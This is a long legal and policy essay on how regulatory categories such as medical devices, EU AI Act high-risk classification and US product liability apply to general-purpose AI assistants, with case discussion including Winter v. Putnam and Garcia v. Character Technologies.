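# How regulatory categories apply to general-purpose AI systems

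## What regulatory categories do, and why general-purpose AI is hard to place

A regulatory category is a class of things, services or people to which a legislature has attached particular duties. Examples include medical devices, consumer products, online platforms, telephone networks, licensed professions and controlled exports. Most are older than modern AI, and the legislators who defined them had fairly specific things in mind, such as a pacemaker, a telephone line or a doctor.

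General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini match none of these descriptions well. The same system can draft a contract, explain a blood test and repair a computer program for the same customer. Regulators, judges, legislators and company lawyers still have to decide which bodies of law apply to it, and the answer affects both its maker and its users. If the system is a medical device, its maker may need a regulator's clearance before selling it. If it is a product, an injured user may recover damages under strict liability, which does not require proof that the maker was careless. If it is neither, the user may have to rely only on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud.

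### What a category fixes

A regulatory category settles four things in advance: what brings a thing or a company under the law (the trigger), who must comply (the duty-holder), what standard they must meet (the test), and when someone checks. Toys are a simple case. In EU law, a toy is anything its maker designs or intends, even partly, for play by children under 14, and that intention is the trigger. The manufacturer is the duty-holder and must meet a list of safety requirements, including rules on small parts and toxic chemicals, before the toy reaches a shop.

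The strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, the main European law on online platforms, applies once a platform reaches 45 million users a month, as Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Technologies of our Time*. Every year the platform operates, the company that runs it must assess the risks it creates for society and reduce them. A US telephone company is a "common carrier" because it offers to transmit the public's messages for a fee. It must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, on just and reasonable terms, and regulators apply that test to its prices and refusals when disputes arise. Lawyers are regulated because of what they do, such as advising a client or speaking for one in court. The duty falls on the individual lawyer, who must pass an exam and a character check before taking a first client.

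The four settings apply together. A judge who classifies an AI assistant as a common carrier gives its developer a duty to serve all comers, even if the case was not about refusal of service.

Small differences in wording can move a system in or out of such a package. Adams and colleagues, whose handbook compares legal definitions of AI for people who draft statutes, describe definitions as choices that decide a law's scope, its enforcement and which institution has authority. In the United States, the wording of statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Adams and colleagues go a little far in concluding that it can no longer leave definitions to agencies. Where a statute doesn't give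 an agency that power, a judge will decide what counts as an AI system.

### Models, systems and agents

The word "AI" covers several different objects, and a law may apply to any of them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many applications. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download. Others keep them on their own computers and sell API access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive the results without possessing the model.

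An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and interface through which people use it. ChatGPT is one system, and a bank's customer-service chatbot that runs on the same model is another. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change or specialise its behaviour. The bank could fine-tune the model on records of old customer calls without knowing how the developer built it.

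An agent is a system that works through many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. METR, a US non-profit evaluation group, builds its test agents by combining a model with software called a "scaffold". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the scaffold as supplying the tools and managing the loop between the model's outputs and their results. The same model may be used in both a chatbot that recommends a refund and an agent that pays it.

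"General-purpose AI" is largely a legal term. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that EU lawmakers created the category, that researchers had hardly used it, and that a fixed label on an unsettled technology gives regulators a false sense of certainty. The criticism has some merit, particularly for the Act's notion of "systemic risk", which researchers still dispute. It applies less to the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which is based on the range of tasks a model can perform and so could still apply if developers changed how they build models. However, the definition does not specify how wide that range must be.

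### One assistant, three kinds of work

Suppose three people use the same AI assistant. A tenant facing eviction asks for a motion to dismiss the landlord's case, and the assistant drafts one with legal arguments and citations. Someone with type 1 diabetes enters a blood glucose reading of 210 mg/dL and a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, and asks how much insulin to take. The assistant allows one unit for every 10 grams, adds two units to bring the reading down, and answers eight. If this person needs only one unit for every 15 grams, the right answer is six, and the extra two units could cause dangerously low blood sugar. A programmer asks for code to take card payments on a shop's website.

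General cognitive work here means reading, reasoning, calculating and writing that a person would otherwise do, done by a system that nobody built for that particular job. The weights, the interface and the monthly fee are the same in all three cases, but the requests differ, so different bodies of law might be relevant. The people involved also differ. If a lawyer had asked for the motion, the draft would have passed through a licensed professional before reaching the court.

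Such systems can now complete long tasks. The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent should complete half the time. METR gives GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original plot the horizon doubled every four months, a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

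A time horizon describes a task's difficulty, measured by how long the task takes a person; agents usually finish several times faster. METR's human benchmark is a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The exact hours are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

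Results are lower and very uneven on day-to-day AI research inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Models do worse still on work that requires judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' performance borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. A medical regulator therefore learns little about an assistant's insulin advice from its record in software, and what the regulator does learn may describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

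### The assumptions under strain

Each of the older categories rests on an assumption about what it covers. These assumptions were reasonable for pacemakers and telephone lines, and nobody had much reason to state them explicitly.

| Assumption | Category that relies on it | What general capability does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The thing has a known purpose | Medical devices, which regulators identify by the use the maker intends (the EU's high-risk AI rules also start from intended purpose) | The maker offers help with almost anything, and the user settles the use with each request |
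| It stays the same after sale | Products, whose defects courts have traditionally judged as of the time of sale | The developer can change the model behind an unchanged name, and customers can fine-tune it |
| Its maker and its user can be told apart | Licensed professions, where the licence belongs to the person who uses the tools and the toolmaker needs none | The tool composes the advice itself, and a customer who fine-tunes it becomes partly its maker |
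| It carries other people's content or produces its own | Platforms and networks | An answer may combine the user's words, retrieved web pages and new text that no human wrote |
| It has a location | Controlled exports | Weights cross a border in a download; with API access, people abroad use a model that never leaves its home country |

Individually, none of these difficulties is new. Software makers have shipped updates after sale for decades, and a laptop has no single purpose either. Adams and colleagues compare the shift from narrow to general AI with the difference between a calculator and a computer, because the developer finds it harder to forecast how others will use a system as its range of possible outputs grows. The comparison is useful partly because of where it fails. Regulators mostly left the computer alone and regulated the programs people ran on it. A dose calculator for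 a laptop has an author with a purpose in mind, but a person who types a glucose reading into a general assistant gets the calculation without any such program or author in between.

### How general-purpose AI differs from task-specific AI

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what changes for regulators. It distinguishes task-specific from general-purpose systems by how developers build them. A team that wants to predict which borrowers will repay collects past loans with known outcomes and trains a system to reproduce those outcomes. A team that builds a general-purpose language model hides words in vast amounts of text and trains the model to supply them, which produces an internal representation of language that is useful for many other tasks. On this view, a general model later fine-tuned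 for lending decisions still counts as general-purpose. Wang and colleagues identify four differences for regulators.

Hiring, credit-scoring and tenant-screening systems all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can sensibly cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model raise more varied concerns. Children's stories raise questions about suitable content, legal drafts about invented citations, and computer code about security holes. A rule that applies to the model itself has to leave out these concerns and rely on technical properties such as size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), which are easy to measure but reveal little about any particular harm.

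The second difference is in evaluation. An evaluator can test a loan model on past cases held back from training. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator can repeat the test. With a general model, the evaluator has to rely on benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning. Scores on these benchmarks are often only weakly related to performance in a given job, and fine-tuning the model or rewording the prompt can change them. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt laws like California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that much of the harm depends on circumstances that arise only after release.

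Third, general-purpose AI involves areas of law that task-specific systems barely touched. Unlike a credit score, generated text can reproduce a novel or libel someone. People have used cloned voices for fraud, and some worry that models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors work with different doctrines and tolerances for risk, and Wang and colleagues expect a single AI framework to serve them badly.

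The last difference is the chain of companies between the developer and the person harmed. The builder of a task-specific system usually knows the customer and the use. A model developer may know neither, which weakens the case for holding it liable, because courts generally limit liability to harm that the defendant could foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that callers plan. Under product law, suppliers of parts are liable if the part itself was defective, if its integration made it defective, or if they took a substantial role in the integration. This rule depends on a court being able to distinguish the part from the finished product. After a model has been fine-tuned, the court often cannot do so, and the parties face a long and expensive dispute over which company's work produced the harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues still would not excuse the developers,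 who are few, powerful and in control of what they release.

The argument is conceptual, with examples but no data on how regulators have fared. It is most persuasive on evaluation and the chain of companies. The claim that models make poor targets needs an exception, which Wang and colleagues supply. They accept rules based on technical properties when rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Weapons assistance is the most likely candidate for such rules, since a rule about use may come too late to prevent harm once a developer has published weights with that ability.

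### The case that existing law is enough

Some lawyers think the problem of classification is overstated. A lender who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether the lender uses a spreadsheet or a general-purpose model, and fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud. Sector rules already govern what people do in hiring, credit, housing and medicine, whatever tools they use. On this view, regulators should enforce existing laws and adapt them where necessary, and a new legal category for AI would mostly add cost.

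Wang and colleagues, who favour regulating uses and consequences in most cases, cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops to show the problem with rules tied to a technique. The law targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which its definition didn't cover. These methods alter genes at random and may carry equal or greater risks. A law aimed at one way of building AI would give developers a similar reason to switch to another.

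The argument holds for rules triggered by conduct, which probably cover most of the harms now in the news. It is much weaker for the categories in the table. Nobody can apply medical device law, common carriage or export control without first deciding what the thing is, so "apply existing law" leaves the original question unanswered. Sector rules also tend to assume that somebody in the sector owes a duty, as the lender does, or a doctor who consults an assistant about a patient. When a person with diabetes consults the assistant alone at home, no doctor is involved, and the classifier has to work out whether the assistant's developer owes a comparable duty.

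### The order of questions

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise legislators to identify the harm, the design of the intervention, and the actor it targets. They distinguish seven kinds of actor, ranging from chip manufacturers and model developers to application deployers and end users. Someone classifying an AI system under existing statutes needs a somewhat different sequence, but should also begin with the harm.

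1. What has happened, or what does someone fear will happen? A wrong dose and a leaked file of weights may involve the same model and have no law in common.
2. Does a rule about conduct already cover it, whatever the tool? If so, that rule applies however the later questions come out, and it may make some of them unnecessary.
3. What exactly is the object: the weights, a system built on them, access through an API, or a single answer? Disputes about "the AI" often mix these up.
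4. Who controls that object, and has anyone changed it? This comes before the choice of category because a change can shift the duty. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer (a professional user) who substantially modifies a system can become its provider, with the duties of the company that put it on the market.
5. Does the object meet the trigger of each candidate category, in the words the legislature used? More than one may apply, since a medical device is usually a product as well.
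6. Does the assumption behind that category hold for this system? Where it fails, a court may still have to apply the statute as written, but the failure shows where the test will give odd results and what a legislature might amend.
7. Can the duty-holder do what the law requires at the moment the law requires it? A developer can test a model for known dangers before release. It cannot at that stage check the dose that a stranger will ask for a year later.

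## Classifying by intended purpose when a system has no single purpose

In the EU, a scalpel is a medical device and an equally sharp kitchen knife is not, because the scalpel's maker sells it for surgery. Much of EU product-safety law works this way, including the rules on toys. The maker's statement of purpose largely decides which law applies and what the maker has to test, and a regulator can read that statement before anyone has used the product. US device law relies on a similar idea, called "intended use".

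The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The maker of a general assistant can't name a single purpose, so someone has to work out what the assistant's purpose is.

### Purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence is the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider's unstated intentions and the customer's plans don't count. Since advertising is part of the evidence, a provider can't document a system for one use and sell it for another.

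Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the Act, which uses "intended purpose" in several provisions besides the definition. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The technical requirements for high-risk systems apply in light of that purpose, and an unplanned change to it after sale can count as a substantial modification. Uncertainty about a system's purpose therefore still affects how the Act applies after the system has been classified.

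Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a provider sells a program that finds common complaints in recordings of customer calls, and a manager uses it to decide which call handlers to dismiss. This is misuse, even though the provider could have foreseen it. Misuse alone does not make a system high-risk, but if a system is already high-risk, the provider must include foreseeable misuse in its assessment of risks.

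Article 6 of the EU AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A general assistant is more likely to become high-risk through Annex III, since it can screen job applicants or assess borrowers without being part of a physical product.

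Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The provider decides for itself whether the system qualifies, documents its reasoning and registers the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

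Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, criticised the Act's reliance on intended purpose while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text. They trace this reliance to the software that dominated public debate in the late 2010s, such as COMPAS, which used a few facts about a defendant to score the risk of reoffending. COMPAS had one use and a known kind of buyer. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 still relied on intended purpose, although GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of June 2020, had none. Lawmakers added provisions for general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which Boine and Rolnick liken to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

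The paper is an unfinished draft about an earlier version of the Act, and the final version has separate rules for models. But the paper's criticism still applies to systems, because Article 6 still depends on purpose. Calling GPT-3 a system without a purpose also doesn't settle how the Act should classify it. A general assistant can never be high-risk if it has no purpose, whatever people do with it, but it is always high-risk if its purposes include everything it can be used for.

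### Paragraph 12, applied to one assistant

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, comes close to the second answer but leaves providers a way out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, still expects market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, to start from the Commission's reading.

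Suppose a provider sells a general assistant, and its usage policy forbids customers from using it in hiring. But a video on the provider's website shows a recruiter uploading 40 CVs and receiving a ranked shortlist of five.

Under paragraph 12, an authority begins by reading the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation that Article 3(12) lists. The Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the article does not mention. Both the ban and the video are therefore evidence.

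The authority then considers how these documents present the assistant. If they describe it as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions, as almost any general assistant's website does, the Commission deems its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk, unless the provider has consistently limited its application or excluded those uses. The Commission says this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ranking CVs with a general assistant meets both conditions.

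The provider will point to its usage policy. But the Commission considers an exclusion alone insufficient where the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote the excluded use, as the video plainly does. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. On this reading, the assistant is high-risk under the Annex III entry for recruitment.

Requiring a human recruiter to approve every shortlist would not change the result. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, not as a factor in whether a use falls within Annex III. Human involvement can help a provider show that one of the four exemptions applies, but none of them covers a tool that evaluates candidates.

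If the provider removes the video and stops offering the assistant to recruiters, the ban on hiring uses probably holds. A harder case is an assistant advertised for "any task", with one line in the terms against hiring. The advertising doesn't promote hiring in particular, but the limit appears only in the terms. BSA, the trade association for business software companies, asked the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) for examples of contractual limits that would be sufficient, since paragraph 12 of the draft gives none. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), many providers have a weaker case for avoiding the high-risk classification because they openly advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

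The Commission's examples for employment show how fine the distinctions become within a single area.

| Task | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring a candidate's own CV to a vacancy | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls the tool, and the employer's selection process is separate |
| Scheduling interviews | Within Annex III but exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Writing a job description from duties and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
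| Writing a job description and choosing the qualifications too | High-risk | The system itself helps decide who is eligible |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk | The scores influence who reaches an interview |

A general assistant can do all five. The exempt examples describe tools with one limited function, so they give little help to a provider whose product also ranks applicants. Classification applies to the whole system, so if ranking applicants is one of its purposes, its harmless uses don't exempt it.

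### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If an insurance broker with 60 staff buys an assistant and sets it up to sift job applications, the broker becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the assistant's original provider excluded hiring uses in every document. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes what a provider must do before putting such a system into service: assess and reduce its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the Act, affix the CE mark (the label for products that meet EU requirements)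 and register it in an EU database.

The broker would have to do this for a model it did not build and can't inspect. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 help somewhat. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 25 now specifies the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider owes to a company in the broker's position. A provider that fails to supply them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

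According to Data Protection Report, a customer becomes a provider by using an off-the-shelf tool for a high-risk purpose, and BSA takes the same view of any high-risk use by a customer. A recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a chat window would then make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer would have to obtain a CE mark. This reading fits awkwardly with the wording of the Act, because the intended purpose is by definition the provider's, and a recruiter's request does not change the provider's documents. DLA Piper avoids the difficulty by treating the user as defining the purpose of a multi-purpose system, but that is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12).

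The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the advocacy group CDT Europe has urged the Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities.

Under paragraph 12, whether the employer is a deployer or a provider can depend on facts it may not know, such as what the provider said in a promotional video. The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25 covers only systems that are not already high-risk. If the provider's advertising has made the assistant high-risk, an employer who ranks applicants with it is using it as intended and remains a deployer. A deployer's duties are much lighter than a provider's, and include telling applicants about the AI and assigning competent people to oversee it. If the provider's exclusion holds, an employer who ranks applicants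 with the assistant becomes the provider.

BSA returned to the subject in September with *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), which objects that the Commission is splitting responsibility between the original provider and the company that changes the use. For a general assistant, the Act's wording seems to make one company or the other responsible, but in practice neither can be sure which. BSA's objection is stronger for complex systems. Under paragraphs 75 and 90 of the draft, a component that performs a narrow procedural task loses its exemption when it forms part of a larger system that influences hiring decisions, even though the component's developer may have had no say in how it was used.

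### When the rules apply, and who will enforce them

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the product rules a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028 for the product rules. One reason was that harmonised standards were late. These are technical specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the rules they cover. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) found that only one, on quality management, had been published. The new dates will not move if the standards are delayed further.

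The Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, although Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year. A company that classifies an assistant now is relying on a draft that may change.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. A provider could launch early to get the exemption, but it probably won't last for a general assistant, because providers replace the underlying model so often.

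The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Commission, which wrote paragraph 12, will therefore usually also apply it to the best-known assistants.

### Is every general assistant high-risk?

Read literally, paragraph 12 treats a general assistant as high-risk by default, and the provider must take steps to avoid that status. DLA Piper calls this a presumption. BSA goes further, arguing that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability, since no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use.

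BSA overstates what the draft requires. The Commission asks providers to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently, but does not require them to make such uses impossible. However, the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses does bring capability into a definition based on the provider's statements. Removing that sentence, as BSA wants, would achieve less than it hopes, because the sentence before it would remain and already deems a broadly marketed system to have high-risk purposes.

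To exclude high-risk uses, a provider would have to rule out the listed uses in all eight areas and keep its sales staff, case studies and demonstrations consistent with that exclusion. A provider that sells to banks, schools and personnel departments would lose business, or would need a separate product for them that complies with the high-risk rules. Separate products seem more likely, and may be a good result, since a hiring product has a purpose that someone can test.

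Compliance would take much more work for an undivided general assistant. Its deemed purposes could include marking exams, assessing borrowers and examining asylum applications. The provider would have to identify the risks of each use and show that the system performs it adequately. General benchmark scores would rarely be enough, so each use would need its own tests, data and instructions. A new model could count as a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment. Probably no provider could do all this well for every use.

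In practice, paragraph 12 would mainly affect marketing. It would usefully stop a provider from attracting customers with a use that its own terms forbid, but it would do less for the job applicant. Removing that use from the provider's website does not change how the assistant ranks CVs, and an employer who still uses the assistant for this may not know that doing so has made the employer a provider.

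### The overlap with foreseeable misuse

Paragraph 12 is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(13). Under the Act, a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is misuse, which adds to the duties of a provider whose system is already high-risk. The Commission restates the distinction between purpose and misuse in paragraph 10, but blurs it in paragraph 12 by using foreseeability to help decide whether a system is high-risk.

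The two can be reconciled on a narrower reading. If a provider sells an assistant for everything and excludes nothing, ranking job applicants is within the intended purpose, so it isn't misuse. If the provider excludes hiring but advertises the assistant for it, the advertisement is evidence of the provider's actual intent. Foreseeability then adds little to what the documents already show. That reading is defensible, and the final guidelines would be clearer if the Commission adopted it expressly.

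Article 5(1a), one of the EU's July 2026 amendments, sets a different kind of test for new bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if such output is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

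The contrast supports BSA's legal argument. When the legislators wanted providers to be responsible for foreseeable uses, they wrote that into the Act and set out what providers could do about them. Article 6 has no such wording for Annex III. The newer test also has a practical advantage, because an authority can try to make an image generator produce the banned material and see whether the safeguards work. Under paragraph 12, an assistant's reliable refusals to rank applicants count in its favour only indirectly, by making that use less feasible.

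### A Texas bill based on decisions

HB 1709, a bill before the Texas legislature in 2025, instead attached duties to AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material effect on a person's access to things such as work, credit or housing. This avoids having to guess what a general assistant is for, but it makes it necessary to determine where a decision begins and ends.

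When an employer asks a language model to draft a job description, the draft may call for a degree or ten years' experience. Those requirements affect who applies and who gets an interview, even though the employer has not yet made a decision about any applicant. The bill's definition was broad enough that it could have covered this use, which would have attached duties such as impact assessments to a task that takes an office worker a few minutes.

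The Commission accepts in its draft that job descriptions can strongly influence who succeeds. It would exempt the tool if a person has chosen the qualifications and treat it as high-risk if the system chooses them. This test is narrower than the Texas definition and easier to defend, but it suits a form with fixed fields better than a conversation. If a recruiter asks for a draft, accepts two of the assistant's suggested requirements, deletes a third and rewords the rest, neither the recruiter nor a regulator could easily tell who chose the final requirements.

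HB 1709 did not become law. Its sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which Texas enacted in June 2025. The new law dropped the high-risk category and, for private companies, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

### The case for regulating by use

Defenders of use-based rules can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer such rules to the alternatives. The ability to sort a list by stated criteria is harmless when used to rank restaurants, but it can keep someone from getting a job when used to rank applicants. A rule aimed at the ability would burden both uses, while a rule aimed at hiring would burden only the second. The Commission gives a similar reason for the closed list in Annex III, which is meant to spare most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary duties. The Commission can add new uses to the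 list without a new Act.

Control is another reason to hold the employer responsible rather than the provider. The employer knows the vacancy and the applicants, and decides whether to follow a ranking, while the provider may not know that the ranking took place. BSA argues that regulators and users are better served when one identifiable company answers for the system, and that this should be the company that chose the high-risk use. The software industry has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it places the cost on customers. But the argument that the employer knows more about the use is still sound, and Wang and colleagues, who have no such interest, also make it.

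The case for treating the customer as the provider is weaker when it comes to the ability to fix the model. The insurance broker can explain its hiring needs, but it can't retrain a model that undervalues applicants with foreign degrees. If a thousand employers use the same model, they may all repeat the same error, and each would have to find it separately. Only the developer can correct it for all of them. The new duties in Article 25 require the developer to assist the customer, but they depend on the customer knowing that it has become a provider and asking for help.

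Like sector rules, use-based rules leave a gap when someone consults an assistant on their own. Annex III mostly avoids this gap because the uses it lists generally involve an employer, a bank, a school or a public authority. But a person who uses an assistant for purely personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act, so a use-based rule for private advice would have to place its duties on the provider, who knows least about the individual case.

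Agents further weaken the assumption that somebody chooses how a system is used. A manager might tell an agent to staff a new office by March, and the agent might decide to search for candidates, score them and write only to the best. The manager never asked for a ranking, and the provider may never have mentioned hiring. The Commission's draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". In this example, the agent chose the high-risk step, but the Act defines the intended purpose by documents that the provider wrote before the manager gave the instruction.

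## Deciding whether an AI system is a product

Careful wording in a provider's documents may keep an assistant out of the EU's high-risk rules, but it won't necessarily protect the provider from a lawsuit by someone the assistant has harmed. In the United States, such lawsuits rest mostly on state law, and their outcome depends a lot on whether the court treats the assistant as a product, a service or a set of ideas. Most states apply strict liability to defective products, while a person harmed by a service, such as an accountant's advice, normally has to prove that the provider was careless.

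James Beck, a defence lawyer writing as Bexis (2023), surveyed the law of all fifty states and found that many product liability statutes cover only tangible things. He also cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, according to which courts unanimously refuse to treat commercial services as products. Software could still qualify under the Restatement, which counts other items as products when people distribute and use them much like tangible goods.

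Treating an AI system as a product helps an injured person less than the term "strict liability" suggests. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that courts developed strict liability for manufacturing faults, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. When people began to sue over product designs, most courts started weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. But strict liability still shifts attention from the company's conduct to its product, and it can affect what evidence a jury hears. In California, a plaintiff can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that a plaintiff with a strict liability claim can use them to prove a defect.

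### The mushroom guide and the compass

The leading case on information is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The court held that the book's ideas and expression are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that strict liability for words would deter people from writing about anything that could lead to an injury. The court also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

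The Ninth Circuit accepted other courts' decisions treating aeronautical charts as products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people rely on directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A compass that leads a hiker over a cliff is defective even though the compass itself did not strike the hiker. The court added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

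A general assistant can fall on both sides of this line in one conversation. It resembles the guide when it explains how insulin works, but is much closer to the compass when it uses a glucose reading and a meal to recommend eight units. Sharkey mentions an AI system that misidentified a mushroom and put someone in hospital, and doubts that the legal outcome should depend on whether the system's answer looks more like a chart or a book.

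*Winter* is also a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit, a federal court, was interpreting California law, and California's own courts are free to disagree. Putnam distributed someone else's text, whereas an AI developer trains the system that composes the answer, so the reasons for excusing a publisher from checking facts don't transfer easily to the developer.

Sharkey would have courts decide whether an AI system is a product by looking at the reasons for strict liability: mass production, the difficulty of proving carelessness, and the maker's ability to prevent harm and spread its cost. By this test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products, because millions of people receive the same underlying system. An agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service. The conclusion about customised agents is less convincing, since a fault in the original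 model may reappear in every customised version. Sharkey partly answers this objection by treating the original model as a component, so its developer may still be liable.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character A.I., an app for talking to AI characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months, spoke mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and believed they were real. In February 2024, he took his own life moments after receiving a message from one of them asking him to come home to her. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

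On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Judge Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway held that the app is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She distinguished allegations about content, including sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide, from allegations about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the company's app had distracted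 him. The claim in that case concerned how the app worked, regardless of the information it displayed.

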